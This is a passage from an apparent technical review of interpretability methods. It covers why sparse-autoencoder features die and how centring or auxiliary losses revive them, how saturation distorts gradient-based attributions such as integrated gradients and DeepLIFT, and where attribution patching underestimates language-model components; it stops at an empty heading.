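Simon and colleagues then compared γ with initial death rates in 454 layers from 19 models. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.89 for death by TopK and 0.82 for death by ReLU. Many of the layers share a model, so these are not 454 independent tests. But the formulas have no parameters to fit, and in artificial data death rates followed γ whether the researchers varied the mean or the spread.

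The result depends on how one measures γ. Simon and colleagues first rescale every activation vector to a common size, since a vector's size doesn't affect which features rank highest on it. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B is −0.61. The ReLU formula also overstates feature death when the signal has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal in 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, enough to make a feature at −6 fire.

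### Which features training revives

γ predicts how many features start out dead, and many of these recover. Simon and colleagues followed them in artificial data with γ = 20. Features that were dead only because they lost the TopK competition mostly revived within about 200,000 steps. The winning features first grew to reproduce the mean and then shrank again, which opened places for others.

Features with permanently negative pre-activations recovered much more slowly, because only the shared bias b can raise their pre-activations, by moving toward μ. When Simon and colleagues froze b, these features stayed dead for the whole run. When b could move, it covered about 90% of the distance to μ in 2 million steps. At γ of 30 or more, it covered only 50–70%, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

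The bias b changes slowly because its effect doesn't grow with the size of the input, as a weight's does. When the mean is large, the live features can reproduce it with small weight changes, while b has to move all the way to the mean. Once the live features reproduce the mean, most of the error that was pushing b toward it is gone. With all weights frozen, b reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps.

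Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times larger. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

Reviving dead features can also kill others. As the activations of the features that TopK selects shrink, some borderline features fall below zero, where ReLU sets them to zero. On one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features killed by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share killed by ReLU rose by 76, so the total barely changed.

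### What the remedies do to the gradient

Resampling periodically gives dead features new weights, based on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. The gradient at the old weights is still zero, but it may not be zero at the new ones. Purely random new weights would help little at high γ, because until b has learned the mean, they are about as likely to leave a feature dead as the old ones were.

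An auxiliary loss gives dead features a task of their own. In the common version, AuxK, the dead features with the largest pre-activations have to reconstruct the error r that the live features leave behind:

L_aux = ‖r − Σ ReLU(pᵢ)dᵢ‖², summed over the chosen dead features

AuxK gives a gradient to a dead feature with a positive pre-activation, even though TopK never selects it. A feature with a negative pre-activation still gets none, because of the ReLU in the formula. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK doesn't speed up b either. At moderate γ, it helps by keeping the pre-activations of borderline features from falling below zero, but at high γ this makes little difference, because most of the permanently negative features were negative from the start.

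AuxK can work very well when the offset is already gone. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on text embeddings for medical search, with 9,216 features and k = 64. Averaged over three runs, AuxK cut dead features from 2,713 to 38. They had set b to the centre of the data before training, which probably explains much of this success, since the features that still died without AuxK would mostly be ones that lost the competition. Raising k also reduced dead features. Without AuxK, 29% were dead at k = 64, 14% at 128 and 4% at 256.

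Ghost gradients, an older technique, also route a gradient through a reconstruction made from dead features. These gradients scale with the exponential of the pre-activation, so a pre-activation of −10 shrinks them by a factor of about 22,000. Simon and colleagues suspect that this is why ghost gradients fail to repair a large offset.

Centring the data removes the shift wᵢ · μ. The simplest way is to start b at the centre, so that every feature's pre-activation varies around zero and no feature starts out permanently negative. In some models, a few inputs with huge activations pull the arithmetic mean far from the typical input, and subtracting that mean can increase the number of dead features. Simon and colleagues recommend using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data.

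Centring does not prevent dead features when nearly all the variation lies in a few directions, because the features that happen to point along them are always selected over the others. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Whitening, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, eliminates these dead features too, but it changes what the SAE learns, since errors in originally low-variance directions now count as much as errors in high-variance ones.

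The measured effects vary widely. The Gemini rows come from Bouchacourt and Brison and the others from Simon and colleagues:

| Activations | Remedy | Measured | Dead without it | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini text embeddings, k = 64 | AuxK, data already centred | after training | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini text embeddings, k = 128 | AuxK, data already centred | after training | 14.1% | 2.0% |
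| ESM3, layer 24 | AuxK | after training | about 75% | about 25% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | centring | after training | about 75% | near 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | centring | at the start | 98% | under 5% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | centring on the mean | at the start | 57.6% | 91.7% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | centring on the geometric median | at the start | 57.6% | 0% |
| Evo1, layer 14 | centring | at the start | 96% | 73% |
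| Evo1, layer 14 | whitening | at the start | 96% | 0% |

Features that fire early in training can also die later. A very strong sparsity penalty killed about 80% of the features in one centred ReLU SAE. The Adam optimizer can also contribute. It divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and both averages decay toward zero while a feature is inactive. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, one new gradient then causes a step of about 3.2 times the learning rate. The same gradient keeps moving the weight on later steps, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate even if the feature never fires again. This can make a feature that has just started firing again go inactive. SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages only for features with a nonzero gradient. It can prevent some deaths but can't revive dead features,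 because they still receive no gradient.

### Whether revived features are useful

A lower death count shows only that more features fire. Simon and colleagues tested whether the features also match known biological concepts, using a list of 187, such as types of protein region, that a dictionary for ESM3 might contain. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 features captured 73 of them, and a centred one of the same size captured 127. The ordinary dictionary therefore missed at least 54 concepts that ESM3 represents. Even a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100. The list is somewhat biased towards SAEs, because it includes only concepts that features of a related model had already predicted moderately well.

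Other methods reduced the number of dead features but made the SAE worse in other ways. Rescaling all of ESM3's activation vectors to the same length reduced dead features to about 20%, but the SAE then captured fewer concepts than the ordinary one, in which 75% of features were dead. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead features because they were much less sparse than intended, with more than 640 features active on each input instead of the target of 64.

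The number of dead features is just as unreliable for comparing SAE designs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so the features each SAE learned could be compared with the known ones. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time to explain the remaining error, never had a dead feature, but their features matched the known ones poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller subsets of the dictionary must also reconstruct the input on their own, matched best but had the most dead features when few features were active per input. Within the Matryoshka design, however, an auxiliary loss tailored to the subsets reduced dead features and improved the matches.

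### Features that fire rarely

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the "dead" features in SynthSAEBench still fire occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive, and concluded that training had settled into a poor solution. These features are unlikely to detect rare concepts, because even the benchmark's rarest known feature should fire about 500 times in the million samples they used for counting. Real text has no such lower limit on how rare a concept can be, so a feature that almost never fires there could still detect something rare.

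Definitions of a dead feature classify these cases differently. Barez and colleagues give the example of counting a feature as dead if it activates on fewer than 0.01% of inputs. The feature with a shift of −4 standard deviations fires on 0.003% of inputs, so it is dead by this rule. Simon and colleagues count a feature as alive if it fires at least once in 100,000 inputs, which this feature has a 96% chance of doing.

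Rare features are also easy to lose when researchers label a dictionary automatically. They usually collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those inputs have in common. A dead feature has no such inputs, so it is left out, and a rare one may have too few. Bouchacourt and Brison required at least five documents and five queries that activate a feature, plus at least one further text for testing the label. They report that 2,379 of the 3,072 features in an SAE met these conditions. Such SAEs had about 167 dead features on average, so roughly 500 of the 693 excluded features were probably alive but rare.

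The label quality scores then describe only the features that remain. In the same study, five medical experts used the labels to predict whether features would fire on given passages, and their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 features. Those 30 came from the 60 features with the highest automatic scores, the top 2% of the dictionary. Simon and colleagues instead plotted a score for all 8,192 features in their dictionary, measuring how consistent each feature's strongest inputs are. For the ordinary ESM3 SAE, the scores fall to zero after about 1,500 features, and the dead features appear as a long flat line.

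## Saturation in attribution to inputs

Because of saturation, an input can have a small gradient even when the network uses it. When a photo contains more than enough evidence for "dog", removing a little of it barely changes the network's confidence, so every pixel of the dog may have a small gradient. Several attribution methods try to avoid this problem by using larger changes to the input.

### Scores from a single gradient

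The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises quickly from 0 and then levels off. Its output increases by 0.993 between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 1. Its slope, 5e^(−5x), has fallen to 0.034 at x = 1, and a saliency map uses this slope as the score for x. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the input's value, 1, so it gives the same score, about 3% of the true change.

Both methods violate the sensitivity axiom on the earlier function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because they give x a score of 0 at x = 2 although x alone changed the output. On f they satisfy it only because 0.034 is not zero. Completeness, a stricter axiom, rules out both failures by requiring the scores of all inputs to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the input x and the baseline x′.

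### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with each derivative evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

The proof of completeness takes two lines. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. For F, multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the full difference of 1.

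Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise users to check this. For f, 20 evenly spaced points (the last one at the input) give 0.874, which is 12% too low, because they sample the steep part near the baseline too coarsely. With 50 points the result is 0.944. The check can detect too few points, but not credit assigned to the wrong inputs, since the total can still be right.

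### Finite differences inside the network

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the input and on a reference input, the baseline, and records how far each neuron's value differs between the two. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of an activation function, which backpropagation would use, with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, as backpropagation does with slopes.

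As x goes from 0 to 2 in F, the pre-activation 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in pre-activation is −1/−2 = 0.5, although the ReLU's slope at x = 2 is 0. The two minus signs in F cancel, so the score of x is 0.5 · 2 = 1. In the two-input version, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 0.5 when both are 1, even though removing either one alone doesn't change y. Integrated gradients gives the same scores but takes many backward passes instead of one.

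The drawback of DeepLIFT is that its scores can depend on how the network is written. The functions ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are equal for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first function, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because equal functions have equal gradients.

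The attributions from both methods also depend on which output is being explained. Suppose the output is σ(x₁ + x₂) and the reference is (0, 0). The sigmoid is 0.5 at the reference, so it can rise by at most 0.5. An input of 50 gets all of this increase if the other input is 0, but two inputs of 100 get only 0.25 each. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the logit, the score before the final sigmoid or softmax.

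### An input that the path never tests

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) gives an example in which integrated gradients misses an input. Let y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 3), so that y rises from 0 to 3. On the straight path between them, x₁ equals x₂, so x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1 and the slope with respect to x₂ is 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 0. Yet if x₁ were removed by setting it to 0, x₂ would keep the output at 2.

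Taking more samples cannot help, because everywhere on this path the function has the same values and gradients as y = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. Any method that uses only outputs and gradients from this path must therefore give both functions the same scores.

Whether the zero is an error depends on the question. Removing x₂ alone changes nothing, so 0 is the correct effect of removing it. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on. If x₁ comes first, it adds 3 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 2 and x₁ adds 1. The averages are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with min(x₁, x₂) and call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. But for someone looking for backup evidence that could sustain a prediction, the zero is a false negative.

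A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, can find such backups. It splits each change into a positive and a negative part and averages the effect of each part with and without the other. If the network computes the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1 − x₁), the rule gives 2 and 1, the same as the Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues compared these methods on a network trained to detect whether a simulated DNA sequence contained two short patterns. When both patterns were present, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule each sometimes gave a strong match to one of them a score of zero or less, even though the network needed both, while RevealCancel never did.

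### Noise from the flat part of the path

On images, integrated gradients can also give large scores to pixels that don't matter. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, followed the logit of the correct class along the path for 2,500 photos. They split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, then compared the total size of the scores from the two parts:

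| Network | Share of the path needed for 90% of the rise | Size of scores from the rest, relative to the rising part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 times |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 times |

By completeness, the scores from the flat part of the path add up to only 10% of the change in output. Individual scores can still be large if they cancel. If one pixel contributes +5 and another −5, both look important even though the output stays the same. Gradients can therefore be nonzero where the output is flat. The function f has only one input, so there are no other scores to cancel, and the flat part adds almost nothing to the score.

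For Inception-v3, scores from the whole path were more similar to those from the flat part (a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction) than to those from the rising part (0.63). Scores from the rising part alone best separated important pixels from unimportant ones. Miglani and colleagues measured this by removing pixels in two orders, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, and taking the area between the two output curves. The area was 0.284 for the rising part, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the flat part.

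Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, weight each gradient instead of cutting the path at a fixed point. The weight is dF/dα, the rate at which the output is changing:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dF/dα dα

They also space the gradient samples unevenly. A first pass measures the output at evenly spaced points along the path, and a second takes more gradient samples where the output rose most. In one example, 31 of 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the path.

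They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photos with an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blurred image in order of their attribution scores, and a deletion test, which blacks them out in the same order. Good attributions make the network's confidence rise quickly in the first test and fall quickly in the second, so a larger area under the confidence curve is better for insertion and a smaller one is better for deletion. On ResNet101, the insertion area was 0.592 for Integrated Decision Gradients, 0.498 for integrated gradients and 0.535 for Miglani and colleagues' truncated version. The deletion areas were 0.108, 0.181 and 0.148, respectively. In a separate comparison, the weighting helped more than the new sample positions. The positions alone raised the insertion area from 0.513 to 0.532, the weights alone raised it to 0.546, and both together raised it to 0.586.

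The weights have side effects that these tests cannot detect, because the tests use only the ranking of the pixels. Completeness can fail even when the output never falls along the path, although Walker and colleagues argue that the method keeps it in that case. For example, f never falls, but the formula gives x a score of 2.5 when the output changes by 0.993. The weights can also create false negatives. For y = x₁ − x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives +1 and −1. The output stays at 0 along the path, so dF/dα is 0 and Integrated Decision Gradients gives both inputs 0. For max(x₁, x₂ − 1) on the same path, it still gives x₂ a score of 0. Any method that uses only that path must do the same if it gives a score of 0 to inputs that the function ignores.

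### Moving the path and the baseline

IG² replaces the straight path with one made of small gradient steps. The steps start at the input and move the network's internal representation closer to that of a reference example from another class. The point where they end is the baseline.

In the maximum example, the steps first lower x₁ from 3 to 2. After that, y can fall only if both inputs fall, so the path lowers x₂ as well and ends at (0, 1), which gives x₂ a nonzero score. If integrated gradients uses this new baseline but follows a straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3), it still gives x₂ a score of zero, because x₁ exceeds x₂ − 1 everywhere except at the start.

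On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge report an insertion score of 0.656 for IG² and 0.476 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. The deletion scores were 0.115 for IG² and 0.205 for integrated gradients. Expected IG, which keeps the straight path but takes its baselines from training images, scored 0.557 on insertion and 0.116 on deletion. IG²'s lower deletion score therefore probably comes mostly from a better baseline, while its new path seems to help with insertion.

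The gains were much smaller for classifying written questions, where IG² scored 0.942 for insertion, integrated gradients 0.937 and plain gradients 0.909. IG² also did worse than other methods in some comparisons. On a synthetic benchmark, its infidelity, an error measure, was 0.021, compared with 0.015 for integrated gradients. On images of defects in computer chips, a Shapley approximation based on DeepLIFT had a better deletion score than IG² (0.029 against 0.036).

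Saturation is more common in some tasks than in others. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on handwritten digits, which suggests that saturation rarely mattered there.

### Two patches that do the same job

Natural photos rarely come with a record of which pixels are redundant, so Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, generated images in which this was known. They optimised two patches on a background of noise until either patch alone produced the same output as both together. A good attribution method should credit both patches. As a control, they made images with one patch that raised the output and another that had no effect on it.

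The redundancy column shows the correlation across images between the two redundant patches' scores. The control column shows the relative credit given to the irrelevant patch, which is ideally 0.

| Method | Redundancy | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (discards negative gradients) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Plain gradient | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM (uses a late layer's activations and gradients) | 0.24 | 0.14 |
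| DeepSHAP (Shapley approximation using DeepLIFT) | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| IBA (replaces hidden activations with noise) | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| Extremal perturbation (finds the smallest sufficient region) | −0.68 | 0.05 |

Extremal perturbation usually selected only one patch, which follows from its design, since one patch is sufficient. IBA also tended to select one patch. Most of the gradient methods credited both patches, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading this as success, because several of these methods also credited the irrelevant patch. Grad-CAM did best on the two tests combined.

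The correlation is also an imperfect measure of fair sharing, because a method that always gave the first patch three times as much credit as the second would have a correlation of 1.

### Noisy gradients

The plain gradient's high control score shows that gradients can be large where they should be small. One possible cause is shattering, in which gradients at neighbouring inputs are almost uncorrelated. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues analysed shattering in ReLU networks with random initial weights in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). In a plain layered network, the variance of the gradient is 1 at any depth, but the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers between the neuron and the output. With 24 layers, the correlation is about 6 in 100 million.

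The factor of 1/2 comes from the paths through the network. Each input activates half of the units in a layer, and a quarter are active for both inputs. A unit that is active for one input therefore has a 1/2 chance of being active for the other, and a path contributes to both gradients only if all its units are active for both inputs.

Connections that skip layers make the decline much slower. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 in a 100-layer network with such connections, normalised activations and each layer's contribution scaled by 0.1. They expect shattering to lessen during training, but their analysis does not cover training.

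Saturation and shattering need different remedies. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs can reduce the noise from shattering, and SmoothGrad does this with randomly perturbed copies of the input. But if the function is nearly flat around the input, the average gradient is small too. For f, the average slope between 0.9 and 1.1 is 0.035, compared with 0.034 at x = 1. To capture the steep part of f, the average must include points much closer to the baseline.

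Some of the noise also reflects what the network computes. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded off the ReLU's kink. Networks with a sharper kink had more fine-grained noise in their gradient maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that smoothing a map afterwards makes it describe a smoother function than the one the network computes.

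### Whether the baseline decides the answer

Every integrated gradients score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the input minus the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of exactly 0, whatever the network does with it. Zhuo and Ge show this with a photo of a Doberman, where a black baseline shifts credit from the dog's dark coat to the white background. A deletion test that blacks out pixels cannot detect this, because blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing.

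A fair criticism is that the choice of baseline partly determines the result. In Zhuo and Ge's experiments with handwritten digits, the strokes that counted as important in the same 5 changed depending on whether the baseline was a 3, a 6 or a 9. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

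Dependence on a baseline is not a reason to return to plain gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input also implicitly uses a baseline of zero. The plain gradient has no baseline only because it does not measure a contribution. An explanation of why a digit is a 5 rather than a 6 should also differ from an explanation of why it is a 5 rather than a 3. It is a mistake to use a black image by default and present the result as the only measure of each pixel's importance.

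Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. Requiring no signal rules out, for example, a photo of a microscope altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline based on the difference one wants to measure, and sometimes averaging over several baselines. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the sequence.

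A baseline can also be too different from the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticises perturbation methods for relying on such baselines.

### Results from 2026

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared several of these methods on six image classifiers, using 200 steps per path. Two of the methods distribute the output's change at each step among the pixels. IDGI does so in proportion to their squared gradients, and the new method, ERIG, uses a softmax of the squared gradients. Guided IG changes the path instead, moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first. The insertion scores were:

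| Network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | IDGI | ERIG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| EfficientNet | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| ViT-Base | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| EVA-02 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Both methods that follow the output's change outperformed integrated gradients on all six networks, which supports Walker and colleagues' basic idea. SmoothGrad came last on all six. Integrated gradients did score higher than every other method on one test, a version of insertion on ResNet101 that measures accuracy instead of confidence.

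ERIG's scores were about 47 times more stable under small changes to the input than those of the next-best method, but they identified important pixels only slightly better, with an average lead of 0.44% on the pixel-ranking tests. The softmax also gives some credit to every input. With the recommended setting, ERIG gives x₂ a score of 1.25 in the maximum example, and the same score when y = x₁ and x₂ has no effect. This breaks the second half of the sensitivity axiom, which requires a score of zero for inputs that do not affect the function's output.

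Rankings of methods also vary between studies. On ResNet101, Walker and colleagues found that Guided IG beat integrated gradients on both insertion (0.547 against 0.498) and deletion (0.155 against 0.181, where lower is better). Myana and colleagues found the reverse on deletion, with scores of 0.577 for Guided IG and 0.388 for integrated gradients. The studies used different settings, such as the number of steps, so a small lead in one study is weak evidence that a method is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

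Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, propose a new path that adds an image's broad structure first and its fine detail later, which reduces noise in the scores. They stress that this path is optimal for reconstructing the image but does not guarantee a faithful explanation, and that the straight line does not guarantee one either.

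Attributions can be unreliable even without saturation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 sparse autoencoder features with the measured effects of changing each feature directly. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients gave the same result as SHAP, a family of Shapley approximations. The scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects and −0.054 with their direction. A linear classifier cannot saturate, so the weak correlations must have another cause.

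## Language-model components that attribution patching underestimates

Researchers also use gradients to score how much each component of a language model contributes to a given behaviour, such as completing "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". They usually examine only the highest-scoring components closely, so they miss components whose scores are wrongly low.

Each transformer layer has a feed-forward block and several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To determine how much a token reads from each available token j, the head takes the dot product of the reading token's query with j's key, which gives a score aⱼ. Softmax turns the scores into weights sⱼ that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, s₁v₁ + … + sₙvₙ.

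### Estimating the effect of a patch

Activation patching needs a clean prompt x, on which the behaviour occurs, and a reference prompt x′, such as the same text with "Beijing" instead of "Barcelona". Let n(x) be the activation of component n on x, and let L measure the behaviour, for example as the negative log-probability of "Spain". The effect of patching n is

I(n) = L(model run on x with n set to n(x′)) − L(model run on x)

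Attribution patching estimates this effect without running the patched model:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken on x

The exact method needs a separate run for each component, which would mean billions of runs in the Chinchilla example, while the estimate needs only three passes. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimate as a filter. They rank components by the size of Î, then measure the true effects of the top ones by activation patching. This second step exposes false positives with relatively few runs, but finding a false negative could mean testing every component that the filter rejected.

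The approach was tested on Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important components with less total computation than any alternative tested, and did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. The components it missed were mostly missed because of saturated attention or cancellation.

### Saturated attention

Suppose a token can attend to only two positions, and its score for position 1 is 8 higher than its score for position 2. The attention weight on position 1 is then σ(8) = 0.9997, where the slope of the softmax is only 0.00034. If patching the key at position 1 lowers that position's score by 12, the weight falls to σ(−4) = 0.018, a drop of 0.98. The gradient-based estimate of the drop is 12 × 0.00034 = 0.004, about 240 times too small.

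The correction from Kramár and colleagues computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

Î(n) = Σ over j of (new sⱼ − old sⱼ) · ∂L/∂sⱼ

In the example, the drop in the weight is now exactly 0.98. This works because a head's output is linear in its attention weights, so the estimate begins after the nonlinear step. For the same reason, the gradient in the one-neuron network at the start gave the right answer for the neuron's activation but not for its pre-activation. This is also why Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after their activation function.

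For queries, the correction combines the reference prompt's queries with the clean prompt's keys. Keys are harder to correct because each one affects the attention of many later tokens, and the compute needed for the obvious calculation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. A more efficient version reduces this to the square. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

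Kramár and colleagues compared the true and estimated ranks of Pythia-12B's attention components on the Barcelona prompt. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large effects far too low. Patching many of these strongly changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the errors. Recomputing the softmax removed most of the false negatives.

### Effects that nearly cancel

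In the earlier example of near-cancellation, a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 gave a true total of 1 but an estimate of only 0.1. GradDrop, the second correction from Kramár and colleagues, breaks up such cancellations by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. With N layers, this gives N estimates for each component, which the method combines as

(|Î₁| + … + |Î_N|) / (N − 1)

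The divisor is N − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always removes its direct effect.

Suppose the component is in layer 1 of a four-layer model and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 3. Blocking layer 1 gives an estimate of 0, blocking layer 2 or 4 leaves it at 0.1, and blocking layer 3 gives 10. The combined score is 10.2 / 3 = 3.4, which is more than three times the true effect, but the component now ranks high enough for someone to test it.

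To check that cancellation caused the false negatives, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. In the example this ratio is 10. The three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that false negative, it must have been between two indirect paths.

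GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the added computation. It also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP*, which combines GradDrop with a softmax correction for attention components. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction, with plain attribution patching for neurons. AtP* still misses a small minority of important components, and they estimate how large the missed effects could be by patching random subsets of the rejected components.

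### Positions that back each other up

Attribution patching can also underestimate a component when the attention weights are far from saturated. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe one such case, which they call attention self-repair, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. When a head reads similar information from several positions, lowering the attention score of one shifts its weight to the others, so the output barely changes.

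Write y for the model's output and gⱼ for ∂y/∂sⱼ, its slope with respect to an attention weight. Raising the score aⱼ raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and ∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sⱼsₖ for k ≠ j

By the chain rule,

∂y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · [(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σ over k ≠ j of sₖgₖ]

The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting that sum gives

∂y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σ over k ≠ j of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

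This formula also covers saturation. If sⱼ is close to 1, every other weight is close to 0, so the sum is too. The sum is also zero if every position with a noticeable weight has the same g.

A head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three positions with values (1, 1, 0) has output y = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Here g equals the values. For position 1, the formula gives a gradient of 0.5 · [0.5 · (1 − 1) + 0 · (1 − 0)] = 0, and position 2 is the same. Position 3 also gets 0, because its own weight is 0. (Softmax weights are never exactly 0, so in a real model these gradients would be tiny rather than 0.) Removing position 1 moves all the weight to position 2 and leaves y at 1. Removing positions 1 and 2 moves all the weight to position 3, and y drops to 0.

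Patching only the key at position 1 therefore has a true effect of zero. Activation patching measures zero, and so does the correction that recomputes the softmax, because the weights change by (−0.5, +0.5, 0) and the two changes cancel. Methods that test one component at a time miss redundant components, whether or not they use gradients.

A new query changes all three scores at once. If it moves the attention to position 3, activation patching finds the full change of −1, but attribution patching adds up three zero gradients and predicts no change. Recomputing the softmax gives the correct change, (−0.5 · 1) + (−0.5 · 1) + (1 · 0) = −1. The same problem affects any earlier component that feeds into both keys, but this correction does not fix it there because it applies only to the queries and keys themselves.

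Edin and colleagues compare redundancy to an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill. If only one soldier is stopped, the prisoner still dies, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither caused the death. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether to measure the joint effect depends on the question. If an intervention would change only one score, that score's individual effect of zero is the right answer.

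A search for self-repair in several language models found it on every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times each. The search covered the most important 1% of attention weights and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and their values of g varied by less than 10%. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the summed effects of removing each alone. The counts depend on the chosen thresholds, though, and don't show how often self-repair changes which components a researcher would select.

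### Changing the backward pass

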